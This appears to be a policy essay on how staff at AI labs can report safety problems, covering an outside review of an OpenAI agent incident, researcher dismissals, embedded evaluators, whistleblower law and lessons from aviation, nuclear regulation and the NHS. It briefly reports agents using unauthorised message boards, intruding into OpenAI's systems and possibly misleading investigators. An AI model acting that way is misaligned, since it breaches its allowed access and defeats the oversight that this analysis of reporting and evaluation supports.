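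The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. If the review had ended after two days, the investigators would have relied on about a fifth as many transcripts, all selected by the company under investigation. By the end, they estimated that they had just over 90 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

The evaluators couldn't search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for each set of data. They also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. They asked to speak to researchers who were investigating the attack, and talked with nine of them in some depth. The report praises these staff for being forthcoming. But researchers can't speak anonymously when an evaluator reaches them through their employer, and they may be careful about criticising a manager.

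OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added one about whether the test had contributed to the problem. OpenAI also chose the review period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded its agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The review also did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned fixes.

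None of the seven questions was about what people at OpenAI had known or decided. Investigators could have asked who first noticed the agents' messages in May, who heard about them and why the company restarted its evaluations in July. The review wasn't designed to find these facts, which a safety committee would need to fix a broken reporting channel.

The investigators also disclosed that they had far too much material to read and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

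OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in places. In return, they could tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they had not managed to describe. They said it had not, except where the report noted otherwise.

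The investigators also admitted knowing that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting investigators in after the next incident. They wrote that such considerations "impacted judgment calls" while they were drafting and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. The admission suggests that an evaluator that refuses payment still isn't fully independent, because it needs the lab to let it back in.

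On 28 July, METR had published a list of what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder, it included running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators got most of the transcripts and some of the interviews. OpenAI deserves credit for agreeing to this without a legal order and for providing more data when the investigators asked, but it decided in advance which parts of its conduct they could examine.

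### The dismissal of three safety researchers

About five weeks after the report came out, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood review, and Balesni had also worked on the company's investigation of the attack. Wang had helped bring about the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July.

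The three fired researchers each gave a different account of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him over the way he communicated with METR, and did not say what he had disclosed or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI had really dismissed him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

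Balesni gave a similar account. He said that in his exit call the company complained that he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang's case had no obvious connection to METR. She said OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email, which she had once needed to access for work. According to KJZZ, she also said she could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

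OpenAI denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It said an investigation had confirmed that all three researchers mishandled sensitive information and broke its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond dealings with an outside group. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also mentioned another breach of trust that the researchers' statements had left out, but did not say what it was. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations on working with outsiders and keeping models easy to monitor.

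Outsiders can't tell which account is right. An employee whose job is to brief an evaluator can still tell it too much, and a company can use a minor breach as an excuse to dismiss a critic. The most useful evidence would be any written rules on what Korbak could share with METR, and what he actually shared. OpenAI has not published either, and METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, the way it handled them probably made staff more cautious. Colleagues know that contact with evaluators was part of the dispute but not what contact was allowed, so their safest course is to avoid evaluators altogether. An employee who has found something wrong will be especially careful, because her news could embarrass the company.

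Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said he would send OpenAI a demand for transparency, Common Dreams reported. Balesni and Korbak had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. That has not happened so far, and on 16 November OpenAI named METR as one of the four organisations in its new programme for outside evaluators.

### Evaluators inside the labs

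That programme grew out of Anthropic's commitment in September to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access to a lab's staff, records and systems. Sam Altman said on the same day that OpenAI would also host them, and spoke of "employee-like access".

OpenAI had already tried a small version of this from 21 July to 11 August, when one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested its system for monitoring agents. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they used company devices that never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the researchers had no right to reveal what it had cut.

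Anthropic now hosts six METR employees. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over publication, and that Anthropic became more open as talks went on.

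METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators on the lowest tier do narrow studies and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is on that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

Under the OpenAI programme, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. According to ITPro, Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

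Apollo has described its terms in the most detail, and they differ sharply from METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Most of what the risk assessment teams can see | Selected models, data and records for set questions |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others |
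| Using what staff say | METR publishes its own findings, subject to redactions | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but never just because a finding is unfavourable |

Suppose the engineer is not on OpenAI's approved list and writes to Apollo about the wrong settings. Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before it could discuss them with her properly. She would have given up, or at least risked, her anonymity to reach people who can't stop the launch.

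Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she argued that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. It said evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and ask the company to confirm what they hear informally.

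A reasonable argument for requiring confirmation is that an engineer may repeat a rumour or misunderstand another team's test, and a false claim in an outside report could do real damage. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule is harder to defend when staff and managers disagree about what happened, because managers then help decide which side Apollo can report.

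The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right for now, because the evaluators get access for set projects and a list of approved contacts, which is far less than an employee has. Anthropic has come much closer, though with only one evaluator.

Anthropic compared its arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is too generous to the labs, because a bank doesn't choose its inspectors and can't send them away. US law also protects bank employees who report possible violations to the banking regulators, while Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR but could withdraw that encouragement.

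### Does the law protect a conversation with an evaluator?

California's SB 53 protects reports to certain officials, managers and colleagues, but not to outside evaluators. METR's staff have laptops and desks at Anthropic but are not Anthropic employees, so SB 53 would not protect an engineer who took her evidence only to them.

She could report to her manager or the Attorney General and then tell METR. That would protect the report but not the conversation with METR. The conversation might even weaken her case, because OpenAI could cite an unauthorised talk with an outsider as its independent reason for dismissing her. Korbak could have the same problem if he argued that OpenAI punished him for his internal warnings, since the company could point to his dealings with METR.

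Under European law, an employer can get round this problem simply by authorising an outsider to receive internal reports on its behalf. The preamble to the EU's Whistleblower Directive names auditors among the outsiders an employer may choose. British law treats a disclosure to an outsider as one made to the employer if the worker follows a procedure the employer has authorised. Google DeepMind could therefore write a procedure under which its London staff's reports to an evaluator are legally protected, if they meet the law's other tests.

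Existing rules on outside evaluation mainly cover what companies must arrange and disclose. SB 53 does not require an audit, but it does require large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and to state how far outside evaluators were involved before a release.

The EU's Code of Practice is stricter. A company that signs it must normally have independent outsiders evaluate a model that poses systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The company must also give some independent evaluators free access after release. It can't retaliate against them for publishing if they follow its disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These rules protect the evaluator. An employee who helps one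 has to rely on the code's separate promise not to punish people who report to the authorities, which don't include private evaluators.

A duty to hire an auditor would not by itself solve the engineer's problem. An audit law would also have to:

- let staff contact the auditor without permission;
- forbid the auditor to reveal who they are;
- add the auditor to the list of protected recipients.

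These are the provisions to look for in Illinois's SB 315, in California's auditor registry and in the proposed federal FRONTIER Act.

Congress could pass a law that overrides state rules of this kind, which lawyers call federal pre-emption. In 2025 House Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order can't cancel a state law on its own, so the administration needs the courts or Congress to do it.

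Supporters of pre-emption argue that one national standard is better than fifty. They have a point about audits, because few people are qualified to audit a frontier lab, and checking the same model against several slightly different state rules would waste their time. Opponents reply that Congress might remove the state rules and put little in their place, leaving only voluntary commitments such as the White House accord.

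The effect of a federal law on staff would depend on its exact wording. A law that overrode only state audit standards could leave SB 53's whistleblower protections in place. One that overrode every state law on frontier AI might remove them, although general employment laws such as section 1102.5 would be more likely to survive. Congress could avoid the problem by setting a national audit standard and letting states protect employees more generously.

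### Independence, secrecy and rules for contact

Labs have good reasons to control what outsiders learn. They worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors, and METR works with several rival companies at once. Hackers also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but an evaluator with access to several labs' unreleased models would be a much more valuable target.

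An auditor's independence depends on access as well as funding. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need fees from labs, but it still relies on OpenAI and Anthropic for access, and they choose their own evaluators. METR hasn't yet lost access for criticising them. It faulted Anthropic's risk report in May and later got the best terms any evaluator has. In October it published weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, and the next month it was in OpenAI's new programme. That is encouraging, but both companies were under heavy public pressure and would have looked bad if they had dropped a critic.

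Much of the conflict between openness and secrecy disappears when the rules limit what staff can share instead of who can speak. To explain her problem, the engineer needs to say which test went wrong and which settings her colleagues used, but she doesn't need to reveal the model's architecture or hand over a file. OpenAI's list of approved contacts would stop her from sharing those details, but an approved researcher could still reveal a trade secret by mistake.

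When METR was negotiating with the labs it asked for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions. A lab could build on those requests with rules like these:

1. Every employee and contractor may talk to the named evaluators about safety. The lab lists the kinds of information they must not share, such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), customer data and legal advice.
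2. The evaluator keeps the person's identity secret unless she agrees to reveal it or a court orders otherwise.
3. Documents stay on the lab's systems. Staff tell the evaluator where to look, and the evaluator asks for a wider batch of records so that the request doesn't point to one person.
4. The evaluator tells the safety committee about an urgent problem within two working days. It also tells the person who raised the problem what happened next.
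5. The lab has a fixed time to correct errors and request redactions. It can't block a finding by refusing to confirm it, and the evaluator may say what kind of information is missing and whether it matters.
6. If the lab accuses someone of sharing too much, it states the rule and the alleged breach in writing. Someone outside her chain of command reviews the case before any dismissal.

The engineer could then speak to an evaluator on the day she found the mistake. The evaluator would ask for the records of all recent hacking tests, confirm that the settings were wrong and warn the committee about a week before the launch. OpenAI would learn of the problem in time to repeat the test, and no technical secrets would have left the company.

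The third rule would fail if only one team had run hacking tests recently, because the request would still point to four or five people. The second rule would make it harder to catch an employee who used the evaluator to pass secrets to a competitor. A lab could partly deal with that by recording what people copy from its systems, but not whom they talk to.

Evaluators might object too, because a team of six with a technical study to finish can't also run a hotline for a company with thousands of staff. Many of the messages would be about pay or a bad manager, and METR or Apollo would need extra people to sort them. If a lab paid for those people directly, it would undermine the evaluator's independence. It would be safer for several labs to pay into a fund and have no say over how the evaluator spent it.

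The sixth rule would put very little burden on a lab. If OpenAI had followed it in October, Korbak would have known exactly what he was accused of doing wrong, and his former colleagues could have kept talking to METR without guessing what might get them dismissed.

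## How aviation, nuclear regulation and health care use several channels

The engineer who found the wrong test settings might tell her manager, Compliance, the Attorney General or an outside evaluator. Most of these routes are too new at AI labs to have much of a record. American aviation, the US nuclear regulator and the English health service have each run several channels side by side for years, long enough to find out which parts staff use and which they trust.

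### A pilot's report in American aviation

Suppose an airline pilot mishears air traffic control and climbs 600 feet above her assigned altitude. No other aircraft is near, and perhaps nobody notices. She has broken a federal rule, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could suspend her licence and her airline could discipline her. This gives her good reason not to report the mistake, even though other pilots may be about to make it too.

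The Aviation Safety Action Program gives her a reason to report it. An airline and the FAA sign an agreement covering one group of employees, such as pilots or mechanics, and the group's union usually signs too. The pilot's report then goes through these steps:

1. She sends it to the airline's programme manager, normally within about a day.
2. The manager passes it to an event review committee. American Institutes for Research's *Best Practices for Airline Safety Event Review Committees* describes the members as the airline, the FAA and a third party, typically the union.
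3. The committee decides whether to accept the report. It turns away cases that involve crime, alcohol, drugs, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety. The FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020) lets the committee use its discretion over late reports.
4. If it accepts the report, it works out why the mistake happened and agrees on a remedy. That might be extra training for the pilot or a clearer cockpit procedure for everyone.
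5. If she completes the training, the FAA does not penalise her, and the airline normally agrees not to discipline her for what she reported.

The FAA gives up punishing some people and in return hears about mistakes it would otherwise never discover. The committee looks into safety problems even when the employee or airline broke federal regulations, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*.

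The three members don't have equal power. The FAA's *AC 120-66B* (2002) defined consensus as the voluntary agreement of every member, including the union's, but under the earlier *AC 120-66A* (2000), the FAA's member decided what to do if the committee could not agree about an apparent violation or someone's fitness to hold a licence. The union can argue the pilot's case directly to the regulator, which is valuable, but it can't protect her if the regulator decides against her.

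In aviation, reporting and representation work together, because a pilot is more likely to admit a mistake to a committee that includes someone from her union. The drawback is that an employment dispute between the union and the airline can shut the reporting channel down. In 2008 the pilots' programme at American Airlines lapsed for months because the union and the airline could not agree on how far it should shield pilots from discipline.

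The programme began as a test with one airline's pilots. Sandia Laboratories studied it during the test and looked closely at how the committee reached consensus, according to the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*. American Institutes for Research later spent 12 months collecting good practice from committees. Both studies are more useful for running a committee than for judging how many accidents it prevents, which would be very hard to measure because airliners rarely crash.

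### NASA's confidential system

Pilots can also write to NASA, which has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. The system exists largely because a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake about six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's.

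The FAA opened a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA took over the scheme because it understood aviation and had no power to punish anyone. Controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it too. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, send the part of the form with the reporter's name back to the reporter, and alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards. They also publish many of the anonymised reports in a database.

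If the FAA learns about the pilot's climb from another source, it can still record a violation. But it normally waives the penalty if her mistake was unintentional and she reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

The airline programme can retrain the pilot and change her airline's procedures, but the people running it need to know who she is. NASA can warn the whole industry without naming her, but can't order any airline to act. Many airline programmes send copies of their reports to NASA, so one report can serve both purposes.

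AI labs have nothing like NASA's system. If OpenAI's agents escape a test environment through a software flaw, the same flaw may exist in software that engineers at Anthropic and Google use. OpenAI can warn them, but an OpenAI employee who thinks the company is too slow to warn them has no neutral body to report the flaw to that would pass it on.

### Three ways to disagree at the nuclear regulator

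The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear reactors. Its staff often disagree about technical questions, and the agency has three formal or semi-formal routes for those who can't settle a disagreement with their colleagues. These routes are for NRC employees, not workers at power plants.

Take an NRC engineer who thinks that colleagues have underestimated the risk of flooding at a reactor. Her route depends mainly on how far the decision has gone:

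| | Open door policy | Non-concurrence | Differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| When she can use it | At any time, on any subject | While the approval is still a draft | Once the agency has taken a position |
| Who receives it | A manager at any level | The managers who approve the document | A senior decision maker, traditionally advised by a panel of three |
| Can she stay anonymous? | Not in a face-to-face talk | No | Yes |
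| What she can do next | Use either formal process | File a differing professional opinion | Appeal to the agency's top staff official |

The channels work well together. An engineer whose objection is rejected at the draft stage can raise it again after the decision, this time anonymously and with different people. Under NRC rules, she keeps her separate right to go to the agency's inspector general, Congress or the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, whether or not she uses the process.

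The NRC reviewed the two formal processes in 2018. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, gathered more than 400 complaints about them from surveys, interviews and written comments. People who had filed objections mostly complained that the processes were ineffective, while the managers who ruled on those objections mostly complained about the workload. Harrison called this conflict the project's biggest challenge.

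Interviews suggested that people stayed away largely because they expected a bad experience, and a major reason they expected one was that they believed objecting achieved little. Harrison therefore recommended an ombudsman, a neutral person who would coach both sides and try to settle disputes informally. NASA, the US drug regulator and Pfizer already had one. He also wanted decision makers to be able to deal quickly with objections that repeated old ones without new evidence.

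Senior managers agreed that the NRC should not make it harder to file an objection. They also agreed that a change in the number of objections was not a measure of success, because the number could rise or fall for good or bad reasons. That matches what Stubben and Welch found about hotlines.

Staff use the formal processes about ten times a year or less, although the agency makes thousands of decisions. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) describes a revision that keeps both processes but makes them much faster:

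| | Earlier | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 business days on average | 11 to 15 business days |
| Differing professional opinion | Target of 135 business days, often missed | 11 to 21 business days |

Two trial cases under the NRC's new non-concurrence process took an average of 7.5 business days. The agency saves time by ranking objections by their importance for safety, checking whether it has dealt with the same issue before, and letting the staff assigned to a case work on nothing else. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had recommended much of this, including ways to settle disagreements before they escalate.

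A quick answer helps everyone, and a system that takes six months to consider a safety objection can hardly influence an urgent decision. However, the pressure for speed came from Congress and from a presidential order aimed at faster licensing. The 2018 review contained two sets of complaints, and the new rules mainly address the managers'. Mike King, the NRC's top staff official, says the rules will not make reviews less thorough, but two trial cases are too few to test that. The ranking step deserves particular attention because people who disagree about a danger usually disagree about its importance.

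A recent case shows that the right to object does not include the power to stop a change. NRC staff proposed new rules for deciding which inspection findings are too minor to pursue, and a colleague filed a non-concurrence. The staff considered the objection while preparing their paper for the commissioners, and it became part of the record. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), which appears to concern the same matter, reports that the commissioners approved the revised screening in March 2026.

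### Guardians in the English health service

The National Health Service (NHS) in England introduced Freedom to Speak Up guardians after a 2015 review by the lawyer Robert Francis, who had earlier investigated appalling care at hospitals in Mid Staffordshire. Each NHS organisation has a guardian to whom any worker can take a concern in confidence. The guardian can go to anyone in the organisation, including the chief executive, but normally passes the concern to someone who can deal with it and then makes sure the worker gets an answer.

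Guardians work alongside line managers, unions, incident reporting systems and outside regulators. They are most useful to people who have raised a concern with their manager without result, or who are afraid to raise it. From 2016 a small national body, the National Guardian's Office, trained them, published figures on their cases and investigated places where speaking up seemed to have failed.

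Guardians handled 7,087 cases in 2017/18 and 38,158 in 2024/25, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026). Some of that growth comes from having more guardians in more organisations. In the six months to September 2025 they handled 18,113, almost the same as a year before. Cases can fall under more than one heading:

- 42 per cent involved inappropriate attitudes or behaviour;
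- 39 per cent involved workers' own safety or wellbeing;
- 18 per cent involved bullying or harassment;
- 17 per cent involved patient safety or quality of care.

An AI lab that appointed a guardian should likewise expect a few warnings about dangerous models among many complaints about managers. Those complaints may still be useful, because a team whose leader bullies people who disagree with him will probably also be slow to report a failed test. But the guardian would need to recognise an urgent technical problem and know who could deal with it the same day.

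About 12 per cent of cases were anonymous, and in 2.6 per cent workers reported suffering for speaking up. The second figure is probably too low, since retaliation can come after a guardian has recorded the case. Of the 5,304 people who gave feedback, 74 per cent said they would speak up again. But fewer than a third of cases produced feedback, and people who had given up on the process may not have replied.

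The annual NHS staff survey covers the whole workforce, most of whom have never been to a guardian, and it gives a less cheerful picture:

| | 2015 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would feel safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice | 68% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Confident that their organisation would address them | 56% | 56.8% | 55.5% |

After ten years of guardians and a fivefold rise in cases, staff are no more confident that anyone will act. The survey suggests that guardians have done more to let people speak than to get their employers to respond. It doesn't prove that guardians failed, because confidence might have fallen without them, and the period included a pandemic and severe staff shortages. Martin, Chew and Dixon-Woods interviewed 51 health leaders and officials for *Senior stakeholder views on policies to foster a culture of openness* (2018). Those interviewed already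 doubted that new procedures would be enough without a change in culture.

### Why the government closed the National Guardian's Office

In 2025 the Department of Health and Social Care published *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape*, in which Penny Dash, a doctor and health service leader, examined six patient safety bodies. The review recommended closing the National Guardian's Office, which closed on 30 June 2026. The guardians stayed because the standard NHS contract still requires them.

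Dash's main argument was that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. Hospitals and other providers now had their own guardians, and NHS England, which runs the health service, also supported them. She thought that being based in the Care Quality Commission, the health inspectorate, made the office remote from the people it was supposed to help. In her view, giving providers full responsibility would draw more attention to staff concerns and get them a faster response.

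She also complained more broadly about the number of organisations that watch over health care. About 40 have a formal role in its quality, and she warned of "the problem of many eyes", in which so many bodies share responsibility that it isn't clear who must act. This is the strongest warning in the NHS case about adding channels at an AI lab. If Compliance, a safety committee and an evaluator all receive the engineer's report, each may assume that another is checking the settings.

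The National Guardian's Office was not necessarily redundant, though. It had 16 staff and cost about £1.5 million a year, roughly £1,000 for each guardian. Hospitals received the concerns, and the office checked how well hospitals dealt with them. Removing it took away that independent check but barely changed the number of places where a nurse could report a problem.

NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* explains who does what now. NHS England supports the guardians and collects figures from hospital trusts and regional health boards, but has paused national collection from family doctors and private providers. Employers must publish their guardians' names and make sure they are trained. The Care Quality Commission checks the arrangements when it inspects a trust. The National Guardian's Office's public register of guardians and its separate investigations have ended. Many of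 the people NHS England consulted thought the investigations had not had their intended effect.

The charity Patient Safety Learning (2026) opposed much of this. It argued that NHS England would be judging its own performance when it analysed how staff felt about speaking up in the NHS. Trusts already varied widely in how much time and money they gave their guardians, and the charity expected the differences to grow. Organisations that welcome criticism will probably manage well without a national office, but one that punishes it may go unnoticed until its next inspection, which could be years away. Experts quoted by Health Service Journal (2026) expected a "chilling effect" on staff.

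NHS England has promised to keep its advice to guardians separate from its role as an official recipient of whistleblowers' reports, but the critics still seem to have the stronger argument. Dash was right that the health service has too many overseers, but she could have merged bodies that do the same job before removing one that checked how employers treat staff who speak up. It is too early to tell whether staff have become less willing to speak, and losing some of the figures will make that harder to find out.

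### One channel for a corporate group, or one for each company?

European companies have had a more technical argument about how many channels they need. The EU Whistleblower Directive requires every company with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel. Many large businesses consist of dozens of legally separate companies, and they assumed that their existing hotline at head office would meet the requirement for all of them.

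In June 2021 the European Commission told them that it would not. It read the Directive as follows:

- A subsidiary with 250 or more workers must have its own channel and handle its own reports.
- A subsidiary with 50 to 249 workers must also have a channel, but can use the parent company's investigators. It must tell staff that someone at head office may see a report, let the reporter object to that, and remain responsible for answering her.
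- Head office can keep its central hotline as an extra route, but can't make it the only one.
- If a problem affects several companies in the group, or the subsidiary has no power to solve it, the subsidiary can pass the report up with the reporter's agreement.

The Commission reasoned that a worker in Lisbon may not trust or even find a hotline in Munich, and that local staff can check facts quickly. Business groups replied that a head office team has more experience and is less likely to be friends with the accused local manager. They also objected to paying for dozens of small channels that might each get two reports a year.

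Some governments sided with the companies. Denmark's law allows group channels. When Germany passed its law in 2023, its government said a subsidiary can appoint its parent company to run its channel, just as it could appoint a law firm, as long as the subsidiary remains responsible for fixing any problem reported. The Commission's reading doesn't bind national courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final answer.

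Both sides have a point, and the Commission's compromise of a local channel alongside a central one seems sensible for most complaints, but it fits AI safety less well. Suppose an American lab has a French subsidiary with 300 staff, and a researcher there finds that the company has tested a model badly. The people who ran the test and the people who can postpone the launch are probably all in San Francisco. A compliance officer in Paris could protect the researcher's identity and explain her rights under French law, but the substance of her report would have to reach California within days to do any good. The rule about sending reports to the parent company with her agreement would therefore matter more to her than the local channel.

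### What AI labs can and can't copy

The American aviation programme depends on the FAA's power to take away a pilot's licence, which makes its promise not to do so valuable to her. No government licenses AI researchers. An engineer at a lab fears losing her job, and only the lab can promise not to dismiss her. Without the FAA, a lab's version of the committee would also have nobody who could settle a dispute between company and staff or make the company carry out a remedy.

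A lab could adopt part of this arrangement on its own. It might set up a review committee with one manager, one representative elected by staff and one outside evaluator such as METR, and give its board's safety committee the final say if they disagreed. OpenAI's board safety committee can already halt a release. This arrangement would be stronger than an ordinary joint workplace safety committee, which can only advise. But the lab could still replace its evaluator, which an airline can't do with the FAA.

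Labs should copy the programme's treatment of honest mistakes. Their reporting policies are mostly written for one person reporting another. In the engineer's case, the colleague who chose the wrong settings may also have noticed his error, and he could explain it faster than anyone. He'll be much more likely to do so if the lab has promised not to punish an honest mistake that he reports promptly. The promise would not cover someone who rigged the test.

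Aviation also has agreed standards, which AI mostly lacks. An event review committee can compare the altitude a pilot flew with the altitude she was assigned. A lab could check test settings the same way if it wrote down the correct ones beforehand. But experts disagree about whether a model that passed every test is safe enough to release, so the lab has no agreed standard for that decision.

The NRC's processes are a better model for such disagreements, since they exist for experts who have the same facts and reach different conclusions. A lab could ask the people who prepared a safety assessment to sign it, let any of them refuse and say why, and attach the refusal to the document that goes to the decision makers. After the launch, anyone could ask for a new review by people who had not worked on the first one. But a lab's panel would have to test arguments against a policy that management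 can rewrite, while an NRC panel can use decades of regulations that the agency has to follow.

The process would also be too slow for the engineer, who has nine days, or six or seven working days. Even the NRC's two trial cases, the fastest on record, took slightly longer. NRC managers may also sign a document before they finish considering an objection to it if they have a "compelling reason". At a lab, almost any manager would find a rival's launch date compelling. A lab that copied the process should hold the release until managers answer the objection, or at least require the safety committee's permission to go ahead without an answer.

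A system like NASA's would be harder to build for AI, though it could do more than any channel inside a single lab. American aviation has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so analysts can keep a pilot anonymous by removing a few details from a report. AI has only half a dozen leading labs, so a description of an unusual test would often reveal the company and perhaps the team. Reports might also contain trade secrets or explain how to break a safeguard. The body receiving the reports would have to keep most of them private and send each lab only the warning it needed, for example that a particular testing tool lets agents reach the internet.

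An independent organization would also need to run it. The labs could pay for it jointly, much as the FAA pays for NASA's system, but pilots trust that system partly because federal rules limit what the FAA can do with their reports. An AI version would need a similar law, or at least a contract in which every lab promises not to try to identify the people who submit reports.

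## Comparing one channel with several

Aviation, nuclear regulation and health care each use several channels, but we can't tell from their records how much an extra channel adds, because nobody has run the same airline or hospital with only one. Probability theory can still show what the benefit of an extra channel depends on. The rates below are all illustrative, because nobody has measured them at an AI lab.

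### Two chances to catch a problem

Suppose a lab has one reporting channel. If a model has a serious fault, there is a 0.6 probability that the channel reveals it and the lab acts in time. If the model is sound, there is a 0.05 probability that a mistaken report delays the release.

The lab then adds a second, independent channel that works equally well. If either channel can make the lab act, a serious fault gets through only when both miss it, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Together the channels therefore catch 0.84 of serious faults. They also delay more sound releases, because the probability that at least one raises a false alarm is 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975. If the lab acts only when both channels raise an alarm, it catches only 0.6², or 0.36, of serious faults, but the probability of a false alarm falls to 0.05², or 0.0025.

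The same trade-off arises when organisations choose projects. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared a "polyarchy", in which either of two units can accept a project, with a "hierarchy", in which both must. According to their 1985 working paper, if each unit accepts a given project with probability p, a polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2 − p) and a hierarchy with probability p². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is positive unless p is 0 or 1, so a polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones. Likewise, letting either of two units accept a warning, instead of requiring both to, lets through more warnings of real faults and more false alarms.

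There are also rules in between. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree. If three independent reviewers have the same rates as the channels above and any two can make the lab act, they do better than one channel on both counts:

| Arrangement | Serious faults caught | Sound releases held up |
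|---|---|---|
| One channel | 60% | 5% |
| Two channels, either can act | 84% | 9.75% |
| Two channels, both must agree | 36% | 0.25% |
| Three reviewers, any two must agree | 64.8% | 0.7% |

The drawback is that the lab has to pay for three full reviews of every release.

The best rule depends on how much harm a missed fault does compared with a needless delay. Suppose a lab makes 1,000 releases and 50 have a serious fault. One channel catches 30 of the faults and delays about 48 sound releases. Two channels, either of which can act, catch 42 and delay about 93. The second channel therefore catches 12 more faults but adds about 45 needless delays, so it is worthwhile if one missed fault does more harm than about 3.8 needless delays. That is clearly true of a fault that could help someone break into hospital networks, but probably not of one that makes the model slightly worse at French.

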